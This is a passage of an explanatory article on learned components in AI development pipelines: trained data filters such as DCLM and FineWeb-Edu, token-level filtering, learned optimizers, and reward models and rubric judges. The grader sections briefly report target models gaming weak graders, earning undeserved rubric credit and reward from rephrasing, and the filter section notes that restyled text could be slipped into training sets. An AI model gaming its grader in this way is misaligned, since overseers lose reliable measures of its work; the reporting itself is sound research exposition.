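# Learned components hidden inside AI development pipelines

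## What is a learned component, and why does it look like infrastructure?

An AI development pipeline is the series of steps that turns raw data into a working model. For a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, the steps run from collecting web pages to testing the finished product. Most of the pipeline is ordinary software, such as scripts, libraries and configuration files. But some parts, called learned components, are themselves trained models, which the developer uses for jobs such as choosing text or marking answers. Their behaviour depends mainly on numbers fitted to data rather than on instructions someone wrote.

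Code is instructions written in a programming language, which a person can open and read. Modern AI models are neural networks, made of layers of small connected calculating units, and weights are the fitted numbers that set the strength of each connection. Stanford HAI's *What are Weights?* describes a trained model as one particular setting of billions of these values. Networks also contain other fitted numbers, but people commonly call them all weights. The weights are stored in a file, which does nothing until some code loads it.

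Every learned component contains some code, so it is useful to ask how much a reader can learn about the component's behavior from it. Code is reviewable if a competent reader can work out from it what the component does on a new input. Mixed cases need finer tests, but this definition is enough to follow what happens in a pipeline.

### The stages of a pipeline

Few developers publish the whole chain, but the US-based Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 models, the larger of which has 32 billion weights.

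Developers start by gathering text, removing duplicates, throwing out what they do not want and deciding how often to repeat the rest. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes drawing a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text. One of the methods used, quality-aware upsampling, repeats the better documents, so something in the pipeline has to rate the documents first.

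In pretraining, the model works through this text and learns to predict what comes next. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo model, the first and longest phase took about nine and a half days on 512 GPUs, which are specialised chips, and then another 35 days on 1,024. Two shorter phases followed, one on 100 billion tokens picked to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and the other on long documents so that the model could handle long inputs.

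The result is a base model, which can continue a piece of text but does not yet follow requests well. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Ettinger and colleagues used two steps to fine-tune the version of Olmo that reasons before it answers. They trained it first on worked examples with the reasoning written out, then on pairs of answers in which one was better than the other.

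In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes two common forms, one with rewards based on human preferences and one with tasks whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics or coding.

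Evaluation means running the model on tests, and it happens throughout development. To save computing power, the Olmo team compared possible recipes on small models before committing to a large one. Small models are hard to test because they often score no better than chance on hard questions, and noise can hide the differences between them. The team pooled related tests, developed substitute measures for small models, and dropped some of the noisiest tests. Developers use test scores in a pipeline like this to help decide what goes into the next model, so whatever produces the scores matters well before the final evaluation.

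All of these stages depend on compilers, which translate program text into instructions for a particular chip, and schedulers, which decide which job runs on which machine and when. They don't affect what data the model is trained on, but they do affect how much training a developer gets for the money. The Olmo run took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the reasoning model, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million if a GPU costs $2 an hour. That is cheap for the industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

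The target model is the model a development pipeline is meant to produce. The term distinguishes it from other trained models that may help produce it, which usually never reach a customer. Which model is the target depends on the pipeline. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek built R1, a large reasoning model, as a target model, then used it as a production tool by fine-tuning smaller models on its outputs.

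Outsiders can trace such relationships for Olmo 3 because the team released its data, intermediate models and code, with separate repositories for training, data processing, deduplication and evaluation. For most of the leading models, outsiders can trace very little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public knowledge of how companies build, safeguard and test their most advanced systems as limited, and mentions development pipelines among the things researchers have found poorly documented. The evidence for claims about learned components therefore varies widely. Sometimes researchers have shown in an experiment that a component works, and sometimes a developer has documented using one in a real pipeline. Often the developer has disclosed nothing, so outsiders don't know whether it uses the component.

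### Training, gradients and optimizers

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors. A program runs the model on a small batch of examples and summarizes its errors as one number, the loss. It then computes, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient. The optimizer turns the gradient into a change in the weights.

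The simplest optimizer in common use is stochastic gradient descent. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t - U(g_t), \qquad U(g_t) = \alpha g_t$$

Here $\phi_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient, and $\alpha$ for the learning rate, a small number that the developer picks. If a weight is 0.80, its gradient is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01, the optimizer subtracts 0.005 and the weight becomes 0.795. The next batch gives a new gradient, and the loop repeats many thousands of times.

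The function $U$ is the update rule. In this version it is very easy to review, because anyone can check the multiplication by hand. Metz and colleagues, then at Google, kept $U$ in the same place but made it a small neural network with its own weights, called $\theta$. It takes in the gradient and other information, such as how far training has progressed, and outputs the change to make.

Finding good values for $\theta$ requires meta-training, which means running a learning procedure on many tasks and adjusting it according to the results. Metz and colleagues had their optimizer train a great many models from start to finish and changed $\theta$ in the direction that lowered those models' final loss.

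The person writing the training program needs to see very little of this. Metz and colleagues designed VeLO to be easy to try on any model written in JAX, a library for numerical computing, that already uses Optax, a library of optimizers for JAX. The programmer can replace the existing optimizer with VeLO and leave the rest of the program mostly unchanged.

### The same call, with different contents

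The same substitution is easier to see in a data filter, because there a reader can compare the two versions line by line. Here is an invented one:

```python
# Version A: a written rule
def score(document):
    return count_punctuation(document) / count_words(document)

# Version B: a trained model
model = load("models/quality.bin")

def score(document):
    return model.predict(document)

# The pipeline, identical in both cases
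for document in crawl:
    if score(document) >= 0.05:
        keep(document)
```

Version A is crude, but a reader can say exactly what it does. The threshold of 0.05 requires at least one punctuation mark for every twenty words. The rule keeps a 400-word news story with 40 marks, which scores 0.1, and discards a bare list of product names, which scores zero. A reader can also predict its mistakes without running it. It will discard a good poem that has no punctuation and keep a page of nonsense that has enough exclamation marks.

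In version B, the reviewer sees the call to `score(document)`, the path to a file, and the threshold, but can't tell from the program text what will happen to the poem. Running the model on the poem would answer the question for that poem but not for the next one. The reviewer can't interpret the threshold from the program text either, because 0.05 is now a point on a scale produced by training, and its meaning depends on examples that aren't in the program.

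The code's change history does not help much either. If a colleague retrains the model and saves it under the old file name, the filter may start keeping different documents even though the code has not changed.

NVIDIA's NeMo Curator, a software package for preparing training data, is one tool built this way. According to NVIDIA's guide *Quality Assessment & Filtering*, every filter in the package has two functions. `score_document` computes a score, and `keep_document` uses that score to decide whether the document stays. NVIDIA's *Classifier and Heuristic Quality Filtering* explains the scheme with a filter that counts words. With the minimum set to 80, it drops any document with fewer than 80 words, a rule anyone can check without knowing machine learning.

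Another filter in NVIDIA's sample code uses a trained language model. It computes perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to that model, and keeps documents that score at or below a set limit. The class is a few lines long, and its one-line scoring function passes the text to a model loaded earlier from a directory. A programmer can read the class in half a minute and learn that it removes high-perplexity text. Which texts score high depends on the model file, and therefore on the text used to train the model.

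NVIDIA's reference entry for the package's language detector is even less informative. It lists two settings, the path to a model file and a minimum score, which defaults to 0.3. Below them, the description of the scoring function is generic text written for filters of any sort.

Learned components look like infrastructure because programmers put different parts behind a common interface, so that they can swap one for another without rewriting everything else. This is good engineering, and it means they usually don't need to look inside the parts. NVIDIA's guide also advises users to place filters that need little compute early, so a word counter may appear a few lines above a neural network in the same script, and the two look alike. None of this involves concealment, and the guide openly separates filters that use rules from filters that use trained classifiers.

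### What "Software 2.0" left out

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led work on self-driving at Tesla, argued in a well-known November 2017 essay, *Software 2.0*, that weights can take the place of written programs. He calls hand-written programs Software 1.0. In Software 2.0, the programmer states a goal, usually as a set of examples, sketches the rough structure of a network, and lets a computer search for weights that meet the goal. Karpathy pointed to image recognition, speech, translation and Go as areas where this had already displaced hand-written methods. He also cited a neural network deep inside ordinary software, which replaced part of a database's lookup machinery and ran up to 70% faster than the standard structure.

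Karpathy compares training to compiling. The dataset and the network's structure are the source code, and the trained network is the binary, the machine-readable file that a compiler produces. The comparison is good for explaining how the work gets done, but less good as a guide to review. A compiler has to preserve the meaning of the source code, so someone who has read a conventional program has a fair idea of what the compiled file will do. Reading a million labelled examples gives no such assurance about the trained network. Karpathy himself wrote that such networks work well but it is very hard to tell how, that they can fail silently by absorbing biases in their data, and that developers would often have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't.

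In the essay, Karpathy writes much less about the tools that do the training. He expected programming teams to split, with most people editing and growing datasets while a few traditional programmers continued to write and maintain the training code, analytics and labelling software. He hints that these tools might be learned too, mentioning labelling tools in which a network proposes the labels and automated searches over network designs, but he does not develop the idea. Five years later, Metz and colleagues started from this gap, observing that deep learning had replaced hand-designed features in many fields while people still trained the models with hand-designed optimizers.

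Trencseni (2025), in *Karpathy*, summarises a later talk in which Karpathy added a third stage, Software 3.0, where the programmer writes instructions in English for a large language model. If a pipeline's grader is built this way, a reviewer can read the instructions, but the score still depends on how the model's weights process them.

Learned components can appear in four main parts of an AI development pipeline. Filters score documents, and when a filter is a trained model (a quality classifier), its scores determine which text the pipeline keeps, drops or repeats. Graders score a model's outputs during training or evaluation, and may be written rules, trained models or both. Update rules turn gradients or experience into changes in a model's weights, and a learned optimizer is an update rule that is itself a small neural network. Schedulers and compilers can choose between options using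 a learned cost model, which is trained to predict how long a program or job will take.

Karpathy's essay also offers a rough way to guess where learned components will catch on. He expected weights to replace hand-written code wherever the right program is hard to write down but a candidate is easy to test repeatedly. Text quality fits the first condition well, since most people find it far easier to sort good pages from bad ones than to write out their rule for doing so. Running time fits the second, because one can run the program and time it. Update rules fit the second condition poorly, because properly testing one means training a model with it, which is slow and expensive. Metz and colleagues add that developers can gather text and images from the internet but have no comparable supply of training tasks for learning update rules.

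## How does a trained data filter decide what a model reads?

Developers mostly build trained data filters, or quality classifiers, in one of two ways. Some collect examples of text they like and train a classifier to distinguish it from ordinary web pages. Others have a large language model rate a sample of pages, then train a smaller model to imitate the ratings. Both methods are called classifier-based quality filtering. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, list GPT-3, Llama and PaLM among the models whose developers have documented using it. Other models are less well documented. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) complain in *DataComp-LM* that even companies that release a model's weights describe its training data only in outline or not at all.

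### From words to a probability

Many filters of the first kind use fastText, a small text classifier that researchers at Facebook released in 2016. It splits a document into words and short runs of neighbouring words, called n-grams. It looks up a vector, a list of numbers fixed during training, for each word and n-gram, then averages these vectors into one. For each label, a linear layer multiplies the numbers in the average by separate trained weights and adds the results to get a score. If the labels are "good" and "web", a standard formula converts the two scores into a probability that the document belongs with the good examples. The filter keeps the document if this probability reaches a threshold.

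Here is the whole calculation for a three-word document, "why leaves fall", with invented vectors of two numbers each.

| Word or bigram | Vector | Contribution to "good" minus "web" |
|---|---|---|
| why | (0.9, 0.1) | −1.6 |
| leaves | (0.2, 0.3) | −2.3 |
| fall | (0.1, 0.4) | −2.9 |
| why leaves | (0.8, 0.0) | −0.8 |
| leaves fall | (0.5, 0.2) | −1.9 |
| **Average** | **(0.5, 0.2)** | **−1.9** |

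Suppose the linear layer has the weights (1, −2) for "good" and (2, 5) for "web". Then

$$s_{\text{good}} = 1(0.5) - 2(0.2) = 0.1, \qquad s_{\text{web}} = 2(0.5) + 5(0.2) = 2.0$$

$$p(\text{good}) = \frac{e^{0.1}}{e^{0.1} + e^{2.0}} \approx 0.13$$

With a threshold of 0.018, the filter keeps the document. Replacing "why" with "autumn" changes two of the five entries. If the vector for "autumn" is (−0.5, 0.7) and the one for "autumn leaves" is (−0.3, 1.4), the average becomes (0, 0.6), the probability falls to about 0.015, and the filter drops the document. A classifier could easily end up with numbers like these if its good examples contained many questions.

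Real filters are larger but do the same arithmetic. The filter in *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses 256 numbers per vector and n-grams of up to three words. Its training set had 600,000 documents, half of them good examples.

The last column of the table shows that fastText is less opaque than most neural networks. Everything after the lookup is multiplication and addition, so a reviewer can reduce each entry to a single number that shows how strongly it pushes the score towards one label or the other. The classifier is in effect a very long list of phrases, each with its own number. A reviewer could look up "why leaves" and learn that it counts for more than "leaves fall". But nobody wrote down a reason for any of the numbers, and the score of a thousand-word page depends on about two thousand of them at once. Word order beyond the length of an n-gram has no effect on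 the score.

### The DCLM filter and its threshold

Li and colleagues built DataComp for Language Models (DCLM) as a contest in choosing training data. Entrants select a subset of a common pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text, train a model of fixed size on it with a fixed recipe, and test the model on 53 tasks. Because only the data differs between entries, a higher score suggests that the entrant chose better data.

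The organisers' own filter is a fastText classifier that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half labelled good and half labelled bad. The good half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly machine-written instructions and answers, and from high-scoring posts on ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The bad half was a random sample of web pages that had already passed a set of written rules. Nobody had judged those pages bad, and many were surely fine.

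The filter keeps the top 10% of documents, which the project's published code implements as a threshold of 0.018112. A page can therefore pass even if the classifier gives it only about a 1 in 55 chance of belonging with the good examples. Like the 0.05 in the invented filter earlier, this threshold is meaningless without the weights, because it marks where one particular set of them divided the top tenth of one pool from the rest. Wang and colleagues left their threshold at fastText's default of 0.5, but a reader can't tell which filter is stricter by comparing the two thresholds, because the probabilities come from different weights.

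### FineWeb-Edu: imitating a language model's marks

The best-known filter of the second kind produced FineWeb-Edu, 1.3 trillion tokens taken from FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token collection of web text. Its makers had Llama 3 70B, a large language model from Meta, score a sample of pages for educational value. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) reprint the instructions in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* The model adds up points to a maximum of five. A page earns the first point for some basic information on an educational topic, and the third if it suits school use, introduces key concepts and is coherent. The fifth goes to pages that are outstanding for teaching at primary or grade school. The model must also justify its total in up to 100 words.

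Running a 70-billion-weight model over the whole web would cost too much, so the developers trained a model with about 110 million weights to predict the scores. It takes up to 512 tokens at a time. The usual cut-off is a score of 3, with 4 as a stricter option.

This threshold is easier to interpret than DCLM's because 3 is a point on a scale described in English. But the filter that runs over the corpus is a small model that never receives the written instructions. It was trained to predict the scores Llama 3 gave based on its interpretation of them, and this training can also pass on other traits of Llama 3. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz checked Llama's scoring by giving the same instructions to people. Three annotators marked each of 100 pages, and their marks averaged 0.77 points below those of a 70-billion-weight Llama model. The researchers had picked pages whose classifier scores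 were especially easy to shift by rewriting, so the sample was not representative. Still, 0.77 points is a large gap on a five-point scale with a cut-off in the middle.

The two designs also differ in cost. Wang and colleagues estimate that scoring 15 trillion tokens takes about 6,000 hours on an H100, a high-end GPU, with a classifier like FineWeb-Edu's, and 1,000 hours with fastText on a machine with 80 ordinary processors and no GPU. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price the Olmo 3 team assumed, the more expensive option costs about $12,000. That is small compared with the cost of a large training run, but it adds up for a team that wants to try dozens of filters.

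### Better scores for the same compute?

The argument for trained filters is that models trained on the text they select score higher than models trained on other text with the same amount of computing. DCLM offers the cleanest test of this. In one experiment, Li and colleagues applied different filters to the same web data, which had already been cleaned using written rules, and trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on 28.8 billion tokens from each filter's output. The scores below are averages over 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing earns 0 and perfect answers earn 100.

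| Method added to the written rules | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| PageRank (keeps pages that others are likely to link to) | 26.1 |
| Removing pages with similar content | 27.1 |
| Linear classifier on a larger model's text vectors | 27.2 |
| Asking a language model whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Perplexity (keeps text that a small model predicts well) | 29.0 |
| Average confidence of a small model in each word | 29.2 |
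| fastText with OpenHermes and ELI5 | 30.2 |

fastText gained 2.7 points over the rules alone, and a long list of phrase prices beat asking a language model about each page. For comparison, Li and colleagues gained 3.4 points at the same scale by changing the program that extracts text from web pages, which is ordinary written code. The trained filter also came on top of the rules and did not replace them, so the experiment can't show how it would do alone.

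The examples used to train a filter matter as much as the method. With larger models (6.9 billion weights, 138 billion tokens), the filter trained on OpenHermes and ELI5 as good examples scored 41.0. Replacing those examples lowered the score to 35.7 with Wikipedia, 34.7 with OpenWebText2 (a collection of web pages) and 37.5 with a mixture like the one behind GPT-3's filter. RefinedWeb, a dataset built mainly with written rules, scored 36.9 at this scale. The starting data differed a little, but it seems that a trained filter with badly chosen examples may do no better than rules. Li and colleagues found their examples by trial and error, and they report that human judgements of quality were of little use for finding good training data.

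Some of the smaller differences could be noise. Keeping 10% of documents scored 1.2 points higher than keeping 15% on the 22 tasks but 0.1 lower on the average of all 53, and Li and colleagues say they could not properly examine variation between runs. The broad ranking of datasets looks more reliable. They compared ten datasets at several model sizes, and the results for the smallest models correlated with those for the largest at 0.838.

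In a second test, Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion weights on about 100 billion tokens from plain FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu, or Ultra-FineWeb, their own fastText selection. The models averaged 42.3, 44.6 and 45.9 respectively over nine English tests. Nearly all of FineWeb-Edu's gain over plain FineWeb came from the two parts of ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, where its model scored 9.4 and 10.8 points higher. Across the other seven tests, gains and losses nearly cancelled, and the average changed by less than 0.1 points. The losses included 2.8 points on a test of common sense and 1.2 on a test of everyday physical reasoning. FineWeb-Edu's filter selects material suited to schoolchildren, and the resulting model was better mainly at school science, which is a useful gain but a narrower one than the word "quality" suggests.

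Ultra-FineWeb did better, gaining about 1.5 points on average across the same seven tests. Its good examples were more varied, including textbooks, instruction data and pages that a language model had scored above 4. Wang and colleagues also warn that the length of training can change which dataset scores higher. FineWeb-Edu beat FineWeb on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, after 8 billion tokens, but after 380 billion, FineWeb was ahead on HellaSwag and several other tests.

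Trained filters raise scores at equal training compute, but how much depends heavily on the tests and on the examples used to train the filter. In DCLM, the good examples consist of questions and answers, and so do most of the tests. To check whether test questions had leaked into their data, Li and colleagues deleted matching passages and retrained. The scores did not fall, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain the gain, but the filter may still be selecting text in the style of a test.

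### What the score tracks

Most people would guess that a filter trained on good examples picks the web pages most like them. Nait Saada and colleagues show that this is not quite right. If a classifier of the first kind works perfectly, its score for a document $x$ is

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{good}}(x)$ is how probable the document is in the good set and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ how probable it is on the web at large. Only the ratio of the two affects the ranking. Take one page with probabilities of 0.010 in the good set and 0.020 on the web, and another with 0.002 and 0.001. The first is five times as typical of the good set, but the second scores higher (0.67 against 0.33) because it is so unusual for the web. The filter therefore removes what is common in the crawl at least as much as it seeks out what is common in the good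 set.

Their experiments support this. As they trained 350-million-weight models on increasingly strict selections, accuracy on the easier part of ARC mostly rose, but the models often became worse at predicting text from the good set itself, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered web data. When the team split one good set into tenths by score, the models kept improving on the top tenth and got sharply worse on the bottom tenth. The filter had in effect selected the part of the good set that was closer to the test questions.

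Nait Saada and colleagues go further and claim that filtered data can beat the good set, by 53.8% to 50.1%, even when the good set is large enough to train on. This result is less striking than it sounds because it compares a strict second round of filtering with a loose first round. No hand-picked set was big enough, so they made the good set by filtering the web and keeping the top 20%. They then trained a second filter with that set as its good examples and kept the top 1%.

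They also tried to define "quality." By their definition, one dataset is cleaner than another if training on it gives better predictions even on the dirtier data. Datasets mostly ranked in the expected order when the researchers made text dirtier by shuffling the words in some documents, but not when they sorted documents by the classifier's score. They concluded that the score measures something closer to style or subject, and that filtering should count only as a way to align a model with its tests.

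In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a classifier with DCLM's recipe and read the documents it ranked lowest and highest. Many of the lowest, with a probability of 0%, were well-formed texts that resembled news, such as an article on companies donating money and medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many of the highest, with 100%, were nonsense. Seo and colleagues suspect that news is common on the web but rare among questions and answers, so the classifier associates its style with bad text. OpenHermes also contains a lot of code and mathematics, which may explain why strings of meaningless symbols scored so well. The paper gives examples but no counts, so it is hard to tell how much of DCLM's final dataset this affects.

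Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how style affects filters of the second kind. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact and add none, then scored both versions. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from two similar NVIDIA classifiers rose by over 0.4. A chatty review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it went from 0.52 to 2.76 after the rewrite gave it a title and an impersonal tone. With a cut-off of 3, about 6% of the pages failed FineWeb-Edu's filter in their original form but passed once rewritten (about 7% according to the paper's abstract). Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested.

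Some of the increase in score is reasonable, because the marking instructions mention coherence and organisation, and a tidy rewrite may well deserve a slightly higher score than a messy original. The tea review's increase is harder to defend, since the rewrite teaches a schoolchild nothing more. Anyone who wants to get text into a training set could exploit this weakness with just an off-the-shelf language model to do the rewriting.

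### Removing a capability token by token

A classifier can also pick out a subject that the developer does not want the model to learn. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used this approach on single tokens instead of whole documents. They wanted a method for keeping dangerous knowledge out of models, but the models they could train were too weak to show dangerous abilities. They used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while leaving knowledge of neighbouring subjects, such as biology, intact.

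Labelling individual tokens by hand would take too long, so researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They had language models describe the features of an autoencoder built for Google's Gemma 2 9B, and kept about 600 that concerned medicine. They counted a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly, or if it activated one and was next to a token already marked as medical. The second rule let them mark a whole phrase like "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

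That procedure was too slow for a full training set, so they used its labels to train a faster classifier, a linear layer on top of small language models that process text in both directions. During the training run, the target model either learned nothing from the flagged tokens or received a blank marker in their place.

Blanking out the tokens made the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Dropping whole documents was equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about 1/30 of the compute. The filtered models did little better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, but their performance in biology fell only slightly. The models span only about two orders of magnitude in training compute, so the 7,000 figure appears to rest on extrapolating the curve for unfiltered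 models below the smallest one.

Rathi and Radford then tested how much bad labels matter. Their best classifier already disagreed with about 11% of the labels from the sparse autoencoder. When they flipped more of its decisions at random, the effect of filtering dropped quickly at first and then levelled off. Lowering the threshold helps because the filter then catches nearly all the medical tokens. It also removes many harmless ones, but a large enough model can learn the harmless material from what remains, with somewhat worse performance on everything else. Surprisingly, a classifier trained on cruder labels, for whole sentences or documents, was only slightly worse at finding the right tokens.

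These results come from research on small models, with a harmless subject. Rathi and Radford say that most leading developers use some basic data filtering for safety, but they don't name anyone who filters token by token in production.

### Rules and word counts

Before trained filters there were written rules, and most pipelines still apply them first. Seo and colleagues list a typical set that dates from 2020:

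- keep only lines that end in a punctuation mark and have at least five words
- drop pages with fewer than three sentences
- drop pages with a word from a list of bad words
- remove lines that mention "Javascript" or "lorem ipsum"

These rules will delete a good table and keep fluent nonsense, but anyone who reads them can predict those mistakes. Rules can also remove a subject from the training data. Rathi and Radford cite an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues (2025), who used a blocklist to filter out dangerous knowledge. The resulting 6.9-billion-weight model was ten times as resistant to being retrained on that knowledge as models with safeguards added after training.

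Seo and colleagues propose something between rules and trained classifiers. They count how often each token occurs in the corpus and divide by the total, which gives the token's overall probability $p(x)$. For each document $d$ they compute two numbers:

$$\mu_d = \text{mean of } \log p(x), \qquad \sigma_d = \text{standard deviation of } p(x)$$

The filter finds the median of each number over the whole corpus and removes the documents furthest from it. The idea comes from linguistics. Very common words, such as "the" and "is", mostly serve a grammatical purpose, while rarer words carry the content. Normal writing mixes the two in fairly stable proportions.

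Suppose, for example, that "the" makes up 5% of a corpus, "on" 1%, and "cat", "sat" and "mat" 0.01% each. For "the cat sat on the mat", the mean of the base-10 log frequencies is about −2.8, and the standard deviation of the raw frequencies is about 0.023. For a list of six nouns, each as rare as "cat", the mean is −4 and the standard deviation is zero. If most documents resemble the sentence, the filter removes the list. It also removes pages full of line breaks, whose tokens are too common, and pages of odd symbols, whose tokens are too rare.

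In their main experiment, Seo and colleagues selected 3 billion of about 6 billion tokens and trained models with 1.5 billion weights. Models trained on the word-count filter's selection averaged 9.2 across 20 tests on which guessing scores 0. The average was 8.2 with a perplexity filter, 7.1 with a fastText classifier, and 5.8 with no extra filtering. Counting took 15 minutes, compared with 216 GPU-hours for perplexity and 3.6 hours for fastText.

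This doesn't show that word counts can replace a filter like DCLM's. The fastText classifier in the comparison used Wikipedia and books as its good examples, and Li and colleagues found that examples like these work much worse than OpenHermes and ELI5. The filters in the comparison also kept half the data, while DCLM's keeps a tenth. All the scores are close to the floor, and on symbolic problems such as arithmetic, the data with no extra filtering did best. The word-count method also measures only the mixture of common and rare words, so it can't rank a clear physics lesson above an equally fluent advertisement.

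For removing junk, though, this filter is far easier to review than a trained classifier. The numbers it takes from data are all counts that anyone can repeat, and Seo and colleagues found that a 1% sample of the corpus gives nearly the same results. Its behaviour can still shift without any change to the code. When the researchers added Chinese text equal to 1% of an English corpus, the filter marked nearly all of the Chinese text as noise. Once the share passed 20%, it marked Chinese pages at about the rate expected by chance. A reviewer who had read the formula and knew the mix of languages could have predicted the change.

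## How does a model-based grader set the reward?

A filter acts on text that already exists, while a grader acts on answers that the target model writes during reinforcement learning. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method, the model writes several answers to the same question and the grader gives each one a reward, often 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". The training program then compares each reward with the rest of the group. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula given by Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on grader errors, is

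$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and $G$ is the number of answers. Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The formula calculates each answer's advantage from the grader's verdicts, whether or not they are correct. If the grader accepts two answers out of eight, each accepted answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If it accepts only one, that answer gets 2.65. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

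### Four kinds of grader

Suppose a training question asks how long a journey takes. The answer key gives "3 hours" and the target model answers "180 minutes". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this mismatch to illustrate the limits of written rules.

A written check compares the answer with the key by following a programmer's instructions. An exact-match check rejects "180 minutes" if the key is "3 hours". A better check converts units first, but only if the programmer thought to include that step. For coding tasks, the written check is usually a set of unit tests, which run the model's program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

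A reward model takes in a question and an answer and outputs one number, which is supposed to be higher for answers that people would prefer. It doesn't need an answer key.

A rubric judge is a language model that receives the answer and a list of criteria in ordinary English, such as "states the travel time" or "mentions the change of trains". It decides which criteria the answer meets, and a short program adds up the points.

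The fourth kind is a hybrid that keeps the answer key but uses a language model to decide whether an answer matches it, so "180 minutes" would probably pass. Developers often check answers against written rules first. In the version Huang and colleagues tested, the model judges only the answers those rules reject.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

People find it hard to give an answer 7.3 out of 10 consistently, but much easier to say which of two answers is better. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons, turns such choices into scores. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, writes the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer $c$ to the rejected answer $r$ as

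$$P(c > r) = \frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c} + e^{s_r}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_c - s_r)}}$$

where $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the scores of the two answers (Lambert uses slightly different letters). The loss for the pair is $-\log P(c > r)$, with the natural logarithm.

Suppose the reward model scores two answers 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is $1/(1 + e^{-0.8}) \approx 0.69$. The loss is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$ if the person did prefer the first answer, and $-\log 0.31 \approx 1.17$ if they preferred the second, to which the model had given a probability of only 0.31. Training changes the weights to reduce the average loss over many pairs, which tends to raise the scores of preferred answers and lower those of rejected ones.

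The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same results as 1.2 and 0.4. A reward of 1.2 therefore means nothing without the scores the same model gives to other answers. Likewise, the DCLM filter's threshold of 0.018 can only be interpreted by comparing it with the scores the filter gives to other documents.

To build a reward model, developers usually start with an existing language model and add a small linear layer. The layer turns the model's internal state at the last token of the answer into one number. Lambert prints the full code, which is short. As with a trained filter, everything the reward model has learned about what people like is in its weights.

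An outcome reward model learns from answers marked right or wrong, and estimates at every token how likely the answer is to end up correct. A process reward model learns from marks on the individual steps of a solution, but it can still reward wording. In one experiment covered by Gupta and Joshi, researchers trained a model against a process reward model and then rephrased its answers, which removed 43% of the gain in reward.

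### Why a rubric looks like a specification

A rubric judge is easier to mistake for ordinary software than a reward model is, because anyone can read its criteria in the repository. Suppose one criterion awards a point if a medical answer "tells the reader when to seek urgent care", and an answer advises the reader to "get this looked at if it gets worse". A reviewer can't tell from the criterion whether this answer will earn the point. That depends on how the judge's weights process the criterion and the answer together, and a different judge may score the same text differently.

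Judges differ widely in accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report a test of 18 judges on criteria whose correct marking was disputed. On the harder half, balanced accuracy (the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones) ranged from 55.65% to 84.81%, where guessing gives 50%. These cases were deliberately difficult, so the range is probably narrower on routine criteria. Judges' marks also differ from people's, as the gap between Llama's marks and the annotators' for FineWeb-Edu showed.

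The rubric itself can also be wrong, and a better judge will not fix that. In one medical experiment in the survey, a weak judge gave the target model credit for more and more criteria as training went on, and the undeserved share of this new credit rose from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, that share did not rise, and the model improved on the rubric. But when other judges compared its answers with the untrained model's without using the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. These judges were also language models, so the result is evidence of a mismatch between the rubric and their preferences more than proof that the answers got worse.

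Reading a rubric is still worthwhile because a reviewer can find a missing or badly worded criterion, which is impossible with a reward model. In another of the surveyed studies, models trained with rubrics written without access to a reference answer scored 32.0 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, compared with 35.9 for models trained with rubrics written with that access.

### The arithmetic of grader error

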